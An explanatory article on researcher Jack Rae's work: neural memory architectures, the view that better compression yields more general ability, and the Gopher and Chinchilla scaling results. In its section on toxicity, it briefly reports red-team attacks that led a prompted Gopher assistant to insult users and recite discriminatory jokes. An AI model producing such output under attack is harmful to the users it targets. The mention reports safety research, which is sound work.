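# Jack Rae on Compression, Scaling and the Path to AGI

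## Jack Rae's career and his early work on memory in neural networks

Jack Rae is an artificial intelligence researcher who argues that the better a statistical model compresses its data, the more general the abilities it learns. He has since added that compression is only one component of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which he sets no fixed threshold.

Rae joined DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, in 2014 and first worked on episodic memory, the memory of particular events, according to his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Scaling "Thinking"*. During those years he also wrote a doctoral thesis at University College London, *Towards Lifelong Reasoning with Sparse and Compressive Memory Systems* (2021). He went on to lead DeepMind's language model group, which built the Gopher model and produced the Chinchilla scaling results. By February 2023 he was a team lead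 at OpenAI, according to the announcement of his talk "Compression for AGI" (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). He contributed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, then returned to Google, where he co-led pretraining for the Gemini models and later led the work on Gemini's "thinking".

In June 2025 he moved again, to Meta. The company announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 30 June (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*), and CTech's *Zuckerberg declares Meta's superintelligence era but one key figure is missing* lists Rae among the recruits. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). AI Engineer's conference speaker page, *Jack Rae*, still described him in September 2026 as an AI researcher at Meta working on the training and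 reasoning of frontier models.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, often a word or part of a word, given the text before it. Its context is the text it can use to make a prediction. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a common measure of the model's size. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

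The loss measures how well the model predicts each token. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is in base 2. Suppose the context is "The ship sailed into the", and the model gives "harbour" a probability of 1/2, "port" 1/4, "storm" 1/8, and all other tokens a combined 1/8. The loss would be 1 bit if the next token were "harbour", 2 bits if it were "port" and 3 bits if it were "storm". If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

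The loss over a longer text is the average of the losses on each token. If the model assigns three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per token. With natural logarithms, the same loss is 2 × 0.693, or about 1.39 nats. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits (or *e* raised to the loss in nats). Here the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for all these measures. Some benchmarks measure per character and others per word, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

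More context generally improves predictions. DeepMind's *A new model and dataset for long-range memory* (2020), a blog post on Rae's research, illustrates this with the 1948 experiments of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon drew letters at random according to how often they occur in English and got gibberish. When he drew whole words by frequency, he got real words in no sensible order. When he made each word depend on the one before it, phrases such as "attack on an English writer" began to appear.

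### The memory problem

A trained model can hold information both in its parameters and in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes input. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these parametric memory and activation memory, and researchers are still studying how their roles differ. Rae's early papers are mostly about activation memory, specifically how much of its earlier input a network should keep and in what form.

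For a long time, the standard way to give a neural network memory was to make it recurrent, especially with a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a single state, a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step, learned gates control how much to add to the state and how much to erase. The state is compact, but it has to hold everything worth knowing about the past. The number of parameters grows with the square of the memory size, because every unit of memory can influence every other unit through its own parameter. DeepMind gives the example of an LSTM with 64 KB of memory, which needs 8 GB of parameters.

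The weakness shows up in tests as well. LAMBADA is a benchmark in which readers can guess the missing word if they have the whole passage, but not from the nearest sentence alone. People score above 70% on it and LSTMs scored 0%, as Rae and Razavi (2020) recount in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*

Attention avoids compressing the past into a fixed-size state by storing activations for every past position. To look something up, the network computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector for each stored position. It turns the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. The Transformer, the design that modern language models build on, uses only attention to carry information from one position in the text to another.

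A transformer needs more computation and storage as its window gets longer. Each token in a window of *n* tokens is compared with the others, so the computation for the window grows as *n*². Storage grows in every layer of the network. An 18-layer Transformer-XL, a 2019 variant that also keeps activations from earlier windows, needed 112 MB of state to model Wikipedia articles that averaged 8 KB, and a 24-layer version used 356 MB. Typical LSTM language models had used between 4 and 64 KB.

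### Reading and writing only a few slots

Rae's first answer came before the Transformer. Colleagues at DeepMind had built the Neural Turing Machine, which attaches an LSTM, called the controller, to an external memory: a table of *N* vectors that the controller can read from and write to. Each read was a weighted average over all *N* rows, and a write could touch every row. Training also required a copy of the entire table for every time step. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, cut these costs with a design called Sparse Access Memory. It works like this:

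1. The controller takes in the current input and puts out a query vector.
2. A search index finds the *K* rows closest to the query, where *K* is typically 4 or 8. The time this takes grows with the logarithm of *N*, not with *N* itself.
3. The network reads a weighted average of those *K* rows and skips the rest.
4. It writes either to the rows it has just read, which updates them, or to the row that has gone unused for longest, which it clears first.
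5. During training, the program logs the handful of changes at each step and undoes them one by one on the way back, so it never needs more than one copy of the table.

With a million rows, one forward and backward pass took the Neural Turing Machine 12 seconds and Sparse Access Memory 7 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1,600 times. With 64,000 rows and a sequence of 100 steps, memory use fell from 29 GiB to 7.8 MiB, a factor of about 3,700. (That leaves out the 53 MiB needed to set up the network and its table.)

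Rae and colleagues tested the network on three tasks from the original Neural Turing Machine work. Even though it looks at only eight rows in a million, it learned to copy a sequence about as well as a network that looks at every row, and it was faster at learning to recall paired items and to sort by priority. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it still worked on sequences of 200,000. But these are toy problems, and the closest thing to language in the main experiments was bAbI, a set of machine-generated puzzles with a vocabulary of about 150 words.

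### Compressing the past instead of discarding it

By 2019 Transformers had overtaken LSTMs in language modelling. Rae's group objected that sparse methods, including his own, still had to store everything and often needed custom code to run efficiently on chips designed for dense matrix arithmetic. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) returned to the older idea of keeping a compact representation of the past, but compressed only older memories.

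Their Compressive Transformer reads text in windows of $n_s$ tokens. After each window, the new activations go into an ordinary memory with $n_m$ slots per layer, and the oldest $n_s$ activations drop out at the other end. A Transformer-XL throws those away. The Compressive Transformer runs them through a small extra network that turns every $c$ of them into one, and it puts the results into a second memory with $n_{cm}$ slots. Attention then covers both memories at once. For a model with $l$ layers, the furthest distance that information can travel is

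$$l \times (n_m + c \cdot n_{cm})$$

tokens, against $l \times n$ for a Transformer-XL with $n$ slots. Split those $n$ slots evenly between the two memories and set $c = 3$, and the reach becomes $l \times (n/2 + 3n/2) = 2ln$. That is twice as far for the same attention cost.

Remembering further back helps little if the compressed entries hold nothing useful, so it matters how the extra network is trained to compress. Rae and colleagues tried training it to preserve enough to rebuild the original activations. They also tried training it only to reproduce what attention would have retrieved from them, which lets it drop anything that attention no longer uses. The second method did better, at 0.973 bits per character against 0.984 on enwik8, a benchmark made of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. Attention normally decreases for older entries, but it rose again where the compressed memory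 began, which suggests that the network was keeping useful information.

The model set records on two benchmarks in 2019. It reached 0.97 bits per character on enwik8, where the group's own Transformer-XL got 0.98. On WikiText-103, a collection of longer Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 17.1, against 18.1 for Transformer-XL. Most of the gain came from rare words. Perplexity fell from 1,123 to 937 for words that occur fewer than 100 times in the training text, but barely changed for common words.

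These are modest improvements, and the same paper mentions a far bigger one. Another group's Transformer, with 8 billion parameters and 170 GB of training text, had scored 10.7 on WikiText-103. Rae and colleagues point out that some of the test articles may have leaked into such a large training set. Even so, the gap suggests that size and data improved results much more than better memory did, and Rae's own work soon moved toward larger models and more data.

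The group also released a benchmark, PG-19, because Transformers had begun to use more than a thousand words of context and the texts in existing benchmarks might soon have been too short to test them. It consists of 28,752 books, about 11 GB of text, from the online library Project Gutenberg, all published before 1919 to avoid copyright problems. The books average 69,000 words, compared with 3,600 for WikiText-103 articles. PG-19 sets no fixed vocabulary, but models that split text into different tokens can still be compared because each model's total loss is divided by the same official word count. The Compressive Transformer had a perplexity of 33.6 on the test books, compared with 36.3 for the Transformer-XL.

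### How much long-range memory a Transformer needs

Both of those models keep the same amount of memory in every layer. Rae and Razavi tested whether that was necessary. They took a 24-layer Transformer-XL and cut the memory of some layers to 128 positions, without changing the number of parameters. With long memories in only 4 evenly spaced layers, the model scored 0.992 bits per character on enwik8, compared with 0.985 with long memories in all 24. Peak memory use in training fell from 3.4 GB to 1.1 GB, and the time per token roughly halved.

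The placement of the long memories mattered more than their number. Twelve in the lowest layers did worse than one in the top layer. Rae and Razavi guess that a network has to assemble characters into words and names before it has anything worth searching for thousands of steps back. They ran each set-up only once, so the smallest differences may be noise, but placement also mattered on WikiText-103. Three long memories spread through an 18-layer model gave a perplexity of 18.4, close to the full model's 18.3, while three in the bottom layers gave 20.1.

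Transformers were harder to use in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns on tasks. The standard design often did no better than acting at random. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), including Rae, made training stable by moving a normalisation step and adding learned gates. Their version, GTrXL, clearly beat LSTMs on tasks that depend on memory.

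Several of Rae's other papers from this period deal with fast learning and compact storage. *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization* (2018) is about learning rare classes quickly. *Memory-based Parameter Adaptation* (2018), by Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues, stored past examples and looked up similar ones to adjust a network's weights on the spot. Neural Bloom Filters are a learned version of a database structure that records which items it has already seen. MERLIN gave an agent an external memory, and Relational Recurrent Neural Networks let stored memories interact to help with reasoning about relations. Other papers cover architecture, sparsity and control. Multiplicative Interactions studied layers that multiply their inputs together, Top-KAST trained networks with most of their weights set to zero, and V-MPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained GTrXL.

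Contexts are now far longer than any in these papers. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that he would never have imagined such progress when he began his doctorate, and that contexts of 1 million or 10 million tokens were starting to approach the scale of a lifetime. Roughly ten books from PG-19 would fit in a million tokens. "But I still don't think memory is solved," he said. He thought a large attention system with its own ways of reading and writing, similar to the Neural Turing Machine, would probably prevail in the end. He also said that a machine most people would recognise as AGI still required, among other things, a much better memory system.

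## The argument that better compression produces more general ability

Rae gave his talk "Compression for AGI" at Stanford's MLSys Seminar on 27 February 2023. The abstract, in Fu's announcement, discusses a hypothesis more than 70 years old that a statistical model that compresses its source data better will learn "more fundamental and general capabilities" from it. Rae thought large language models were beginning to confirm this. He also described them as state-of-the-art lossless compressors, meaning they can store data in fewer bits than other methods while allowing the original to be recovered exactly.

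That second claim is surprising at first, because hardly anyone compresses files with a language model, and the model itself can take up more than a hundred gigabytes. The claim makes sense only once you know how a prediction becomes a compressed file and what that file has to contain.

### How a prediction becomes a code

The method is arithmetic coding, which Li explains step by step in *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from Tsinghua University. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides it the same way among the candidates for the following token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The compressed file is a binary fraction that lies inside the last slice.

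Take the sentence about the ship again. "Harbour" has a probability of 1/2 and gets the slice from 0 to 1/2, while "port" has 1/4 and gets the slice from 1/2 to 3/4. Every number in the second slice starts with 0.10 in binary, so the two bits 1 and 0 are enough to identify "port". If the model gives the token after that a probability of 1/2, the slice halves and the code grows by one bit. In general a token with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is exactly its loss. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

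$$\text{code length} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = n \times \text{average loss in bits.}$$

Training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to produce shorter compressed files. To reverse the encoding, the decoder needs the same probabilities at every token, and it seems to need a copy of the model to get them.

### Sending the data but not the model

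Rae's talk gets around this by having the sender and the receiver train a model in step. An, Song and Li (2024), in *Physics in Next-token Prediction*, credit him with the picture of a dataset passing from one party to another token by token, and they write out its cost in equations. The full procedure looks like this:

1. Both parties run the same training program with the same random seed, so their untrained models are identical.
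2. The sender's model predicts the next token. The sender encodes the actual token with those probabilities and transmits the bits.
3. The receiver's model makes the same prediction, which lets the receiver decode the token.
4. Both models take the same training step on that token, so they stay identical for the next one.

The message contains only the training program and the coded tokens, but the receiver ends up with the whole dataset and a trained model. The length of each coded token is the model's loss on that token *before* training on it, so the total length of the coded tokens is the area under the training loss curve. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, credits Rae with this measure. A model scores better on it by learning quickly as well as by ending at a low loss.

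Suppose the dataset has a trillion tokens of 4 bytes each, or 4 TB, and the average loss on this first pass is 2.5 bits per token. The coded tokens take 2.5 trillion bits, about 312 GB, so the data shrink by a factor of 12.8. The training program might add a megabyte. If the sender also had to transmit 65 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that would add 130 GB and the ratio would fall to about 9.

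This would be a terrible way to store data in practice, because the receiver would have to repeat the entire training run with arithmetic that matches the sender's bit for bit. But it gives a fair count of the information involved, and Rae applied it to LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released a few days earlier. For the same number of tokens, the larger LLaMA models have less area under their loss curves. By a rough estimate, their compression ratio is about 14.

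The best Hutter Prize entry at the time had a ratio of 8.7. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, launched this prize for lossless compression in 2006 with €50,000, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*. The two ratios aren't really comparable. The prize uses one gigabyte of Wikipedia and restricts computing time, while a model that reads a trillion tokens has far more opportunity to reuse what it has learned.

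### Why a short description might help with new problems

None of this shows that a good compressor can do anything besides compress. Two programs might translate English into French, one with an enormous table of English sentences and their translations, and the other with a dictionary and rules of grammar. Both can translate the sentences in the table, but the first program is much longer and can't translate any others.

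The minimum description length principle makes a general rule out of such cases. It prefers the model $\theta$ with the smallest total

$$L(\theta) + L(x \mid \theta),$$

where the first term is the length of the model's description and the second is the length of the data $x$ once the model is known. Patterns that recur are cheaper to put in the model, while details specific to one sample stay in the second term, as *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains.

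Taken to its limit, this leads to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. The digits of pi look random, but a short program prints them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea. His predictor considers every program $q$ whose output begins with the data seen so far, and each extra bit in a program halves its weight, a rule that *A theory of incremental compression* (2019) describes as optimal for prediction. The probability of a string $x$ is

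$$M(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits.

Now suppose that the data really come from some computable distribution $\mu$, and that the shortest program for $\mu$ has $K(\mu)$ bits. That program is in the sum, so $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, apart from a constant that depends on the computer. In terms of code length, Solomonoff's predictor wastes at most about $K(\mu)$ bits compared with someone who knew the true distribution from the start, however long the data are. For binary data this also limits the total expected error of its predictions:

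$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu).$$

If the true distribution has a 1,000-bit program, the squared errors total at most about 347 over infinitely many predictions, so they must shrink towards zero.

These results and the equality between loss and code length are theorems, but the step to general ability is still a conjecture. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, and the error bound covers only more data from the same source, not new tasks. Li calls the idea that language models roughly approximate this predictor a hypothesis and lists problems with it: models have a limited size, transformers can't represent certain compositions of functions, and even some simple programs are very hard to learn from examples. An and colleagues infer directly from the equations for code length that better compression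 makes a model more intelligent, but they don't prove that step.

There is some evidence from a small experiment that training favours short descriptions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes training a network on each of the 256 ways to assign two-bit labels to four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle), starting from the same initial weights each time. The network learned systematic assignments, with one bit for colour and one for shape, faster than arbitrary one-to-one assignments. Across all 256, learning time and description length had a correlation above 0.65. The network learned fastest when every object had the same label, which is very short to describe but useless, so a description has to be accurate as well as short.

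Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related argument in his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*: a program that compresses two datasets together has to find the structure they share, which could explain why learning from unlabelled text helps with other tasks. His version uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints one dataset when given the other. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* records a gap raised in the discussion, that the order of the data doesn't change this quantity but does affect how a neural network trains.

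### Testing compression against ability

Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested whether a text model could compress other kinds of data. They combined Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, with arithmetic coding. This reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for audio. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that the model compressed English text about twelvefold. The common program gzip compresses most text only about threefold, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026).

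The image and audio results are the interesting ones for Rae's argument because Chinchilla had trained mainly on text. It presumably had to pick up the patterns in pixels and sound from context, which looks like a general skill. But the compression figures don't count the model's weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, while a standard Wikipedia test file is 1 GB. Sending the model along with the compressed file would therefore take over 140 times as much data as sending the original.

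A more direct test of the thesis is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress related text in each area, such as GitHub code for coding. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. The models came from many organisations, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain the result.

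A correlation this strong makes compression a useful measure of ability, but it doesn't show that compression produces the ability. Larger models with more training data tend to compress better and score better on tests of ability, and either size or data could cause both results. Memorisation can also inflate a model's compression score on text from before the end of its training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) tested 14 models on material from before and after that point, and many of them compressed the newer material significantly worse.

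*Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of which was titled *Understanding is Compression* (2024), starts from the view that all understanding is compression. It presents a system called LMCompress, which roughly doubled the compression ratios of the standard lossless methods for images, audio and video, and quadrupled that of bz2 for text. But LMCompress used different models for different media, so its results are weaker evidence than the Chinchilla test that a single model can be general. They mainly support the claim that good models make good compressors, while Rae's thesis depends on the reverse claim, that better compression produces better models.

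The experiment that best separates compression from scale is Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It tested a system on puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The system did no pretraining. For each puzzle, it started with a fresh network and searched for a short description of that puzzle's grids, which gave the answer as a by-product. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Size and training data can't explain this result, because the network was tiny and had almost no data to train on. But the researchers designed the network specifically for grid puzzles, so some of the ability came from them.

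### Whether the weights should count

The Hutter Prize adds the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, because otherwise a contestant could put all of Wikipedia inside the decompressor and send a single bit. Under this rule, using a 140 GB model to compress a 1 GB file gives a total far larger than the original file.

*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) replies that in Claude Shannon's original set-up the complexity of the algorithm doesn't count, provided that both sides agree in advance on fixed parameters. This is correct as information theory, but it doesn't address the cheating contestant. Rae's procedure does, because the two sides share no trained weights in advance. Everything the model has learned about the data comes from tokens whose encoded length is already in the total. However, this works only for data that the model trains on from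 scratch. Tests like the ones above use finished models, so they depend on text that the models weren't trained on.

### The blurry JPEG

In a 2023 essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compression to argue against language models, comparing ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. JPEG is a lossy image format, which saves space by throwing away detail that people rarely notice. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Chiang's view is that a model can't give back the exact words it has read, so it produces something similar, and readers mistake this for reasoning or understanding.

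In his talk, Rae disagreed with Chiang and said the compression is lossless. That is true of the whole procedure, in which the coded tokens correct every wrong guess. But a person who uses ChatGPT gets only the trained weights, and Chiang was right that these can't reproduce the training data.

The model may still understand something. *Representation in large language models* argues that compression may be how models form useful internal representations. Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepts that JPEG and language models share a conceptual background, since he sees a compression algorithm as producing a concise description of a distribution. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a companion to a 2026 paper from Princeton, holds that loss makes generalisation possible. A lossy format has to keep what matters and forget the rest, rather than memorise everything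 as a lossless format or the translation table does.

This is mostly compatible with Rae's position, although it sounds like the opposite. In a two-part description, the model also omits the details of individual samples, and the residual code supplies them. Conklin is talking about the model alone, while Rae is talking about the combined length of the model and the residual code.

### What the bits pay for

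A harder problem for the thesis is that the loss weights every bit equally. Suppose a worked solution to a mathematics problem has 1,000 tokens and takes 2,500 bits to encode. A weak model that gives the correct final answer a probability of 1/1,000 needs about 10 bits to encode it, while a model that can do the calculation needs almost none. The saving is 0.4% of the total, and predicting the writer's adjectives slightly better could save just as much.

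Defenders can reply that a model learns the easy patterns first, leaving only harder ones. That is plausible, but some of what remains is trivia. In experiments Li describes, which used invented biographies of 400,000 people, models learned the sentence patterns early and then learned common facts before rare ones. Late improvements in compression may therefore come partly from memorizing rare facts, such as the birthplaces of obscure people.

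No model can predict every detail of its data, and scaling laws include an estimate of the loss that remains as a result. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives a proof that training a model to a loss below the entropy of its data (the average amount of unpredictable information) makes it generalise worse. Rae's accounting partly guards against this because it counts only the loss when the model first sees each token, before it can have memorised it.

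For many purposes, the exact wording of an answer doesn't matter. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a question-and-answer protocol that can sometimes convey a model's response in fewer than 10 bits, as little as a hundredth of what earlier lossless methods with language models needed. The protocol is designed to keep the substance of the response but not its wording, though it doesn't preserve quality on every problem. If so few bits can convey what someone wanted from an answer, total code length is a rather indirect measure of usefulness.

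### Prediction and action

Even a perfect compressor works on data that someone else has collected. Li makes this point on a slide that reads "Compression ≠ AGI!!" He argues that compression explains how an agent can find the regularities in its observations, but not what drives it to explore and gather new observations. He also doubts that compression alone covers mathematical reasoning, since someone has to decide which of countless possible theorems are worth proving.

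Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, AIXI, has the same division. It uses Solomonoff's predictor to forecast observations and rewards, and a separate rule picks the action with the highest expected total reward. So Hutter, who founded the compression prize, didn't treat prediction as the whole of intelligence. *Agentic System as Compressor* tries to extend the compression view from single models to whole agent systems, but the goals still have to come from something other than a measure of how compactly a system describes its data.

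Rae himself expected some gaps to remain. In the abstract that Fu circulated, he said he would discuss emergent capabilities and "persistent limitations" on the path to optimal compression. In 2025 he said AGI still required a much better memory system, among other things.

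## Scaling pretraining: Gopher, Chinchilla and what followed

If better compression does lead to more general ability, a lab will want to know how to get the lowest loss for its money. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its number of parameters grows. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. A lab can train small models, fit the curve and predict a large model's loss before paying to train it.

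Rae's group at DeepMind built Gopher by making an established design much bigger. A few months later, many of the same people showed that Gopher was the wrong size for the compute used to train it.

### Gopher

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained six transformers with 44 million to 280 billion parameters and named the largest Gopher. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset, with a context of 2,048 tokens, to isolate the effect of size and the extra compute that comes with it. They tested the models on 152 tasks, mostly multiple-choice. Gopher beat the best published result from other language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one.

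The paper's introduction already ties language modelling to compression and intelligence through Shannon's work. It also concedes that next-token prediction is "only an approximation to any specific goal", because the model has to predict everything in a text, not just the parts someone cares about. So more than a year before his talk, Rae knew of the objection that loss weights every bit equally.

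Gopher scored over 25% higher than the best smaller model on 79 tasks, up to 25% higher on another 57, and no higher on the remaining 16. The gains were largest in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine, science and the humanities, and in reading comprehension. On RACE-h, a set of high-school reading exams, the 7.1-billion-parameter model got 30.6%, not far above guessing, while Gopher got 71.6%.

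Scale helped much less with mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than smaller models on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. In fact-checking, larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those without enough evidence either way. The team attributed the improvement to a larger store of facts rather than a deeper understanding of misinformation.

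### The MassiveText dataset

Gopher's results also depended on its training data. The group built a collection called MassiveText, with 2.35 billion documents and about 10.5 TB of text, and trained on roughly an eighth of its tokens. They drew from six sources in fixed proportions:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages the team collected) | 506 billion | 48% |
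| Books | 560 billion | 27% |
| C4 (an existing web dataset) | 182 billion | 10% |
| News | 676 billion | 10% |
| GitHub (code) | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% |

To choose these weights, the team fixed the shares of Wikipedia and code, tried seven mixtures of the other four sources and kept one that did well on all four test sets. Wikipedia's 2% share comes to 6 billion tokens, so Gopher's training went through it about one and a half times.

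Much of the web is spam, menus and machine-generated filler. The pipeline removed it in stages:

1. It dropped documents that weren't in English, and web pages that Google's SafeSearch filter flagged as explicit.
2. It extracted the main text from the HTML of the MassiveWeb pages.
3. It applied simple quality rules to those pages. A page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of its words had to contain a letter. It also had to include at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with".
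4. It removed repetitive pages, for example those where over 30% of the lines were duplicates, or where the most frequent two-word phrase made up over 20% of the characters.
5. It deleted exact copies and near-copies of documents in every source except Wikipedia and GitHub. To find near-copies, it listed every run of 13 consecutive words or tokens in two documents and divided the number they shared by the number of distinct runs in both. If the result was above 0.8, it deleted one of the two.
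6. It used the same measure to remove training documents that resembled the test data, and also removed the Wikipedia pages that WikiText-103 uses for testing.

The last step couldn't cover some benchmarks, including a large text collection called the Pile, because they appeared after the team had gathered its data. Parts of them may therefore have been in the training set.

The group decided against the common approach of training a classifier to prefer pages that resemble Wikipedia or another trusted source, because they worried that this would erase some dialects and writing styles. In trials with 1.4-billion-parameter models, their cruder quality rules still lowered the loss on test texts dramatically, and removing duplicates lowered it further.

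### Harmful output at different sizes

A model that predicts its training data well will also predict the unpleasant parts well. Rae and colleagues tested how much this changes with model size, using Perspective API, a classifier that scores how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion.

The Gopher team gave its models about 10,000 sentence openings from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. When an opening was toxic, larger models continued it in a more toxic way, although the effect levelled off at around 7.1 billion parameters. Without an opening, toxicity was low at every size, and slightly lower than in the training data. So the larger models matched the tone of the text they were given more closely, but weren't more toxic in general.

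This also suggests a remedy, since the context can set a different tone. When the team put a description of a respectful, polite assistant at the start of the context, toxicity no longer rose with model size. But this was a weak safeguard. In separate work, Ethan Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write attacks that got the assistant to insult users and recite discriminatory jokes.

Larger models were also better at recognising toxicity. With 20 labelled examples in its context, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, meaning it would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one about 76% of the time. The smaller models did about as well as chance, or worse. But Gopher's errors were biased against some social groups.

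To measure gender bias about occupations, the team gave the models phrases such as "The carpenter was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The bias had no consistent relationship with model size, but it changed when they replaced "was" with "is", so the measure looks fragile. In a second test, Winogender, a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy rose with model size but stayed lower on sentences where the right answer goes against an occupational stereotype.

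The dialect test measured loss directly. At every size, the models had a higher perplexity on tweets in African American-aligned English than on tweets in White-aligned English. Both perplexities fell at about the same rate as the models grew, so the gap never closed. A compressor built on these models would therefore need more bits to store the African American-aligned tweets.

### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

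Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter. Other large models of the time had similar ratios, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. They recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice. Rae was one of the authors. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget, doubling the model halves the text it can read. To find the best split, they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways:

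- They took models of fixed sizes, trained each for four different lengths of time, and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and its lowest point was the best size for that budget.
- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

The three methods all led to the conclusion that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model and the number of training tokens should each be roughly 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. The loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run whose schedule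 ends at that point, and this skewed the estimate towards larger models.

The formula from the third method is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable, so it's a floor that no compressor can beat on average. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of finite training data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with loss in nats per token. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

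$$1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 \approx 1.99.$$

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term. By this formula, 1% more data would have lowered its loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters, for the same extra compute.

The team then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute budget as Gopher. Its predicted loss is

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

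Chinchilla's loss is only 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, but most of the loss is unavoidable, and this difference is almost a fifth of the avoidable part. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it raised the RACE-h score from 71.6% to 82.3%. It did worse than Gopher in only four MMLU subjects, though these included college mathematics and formal logic. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's, so the lower loss didn't bring more toxicity there.

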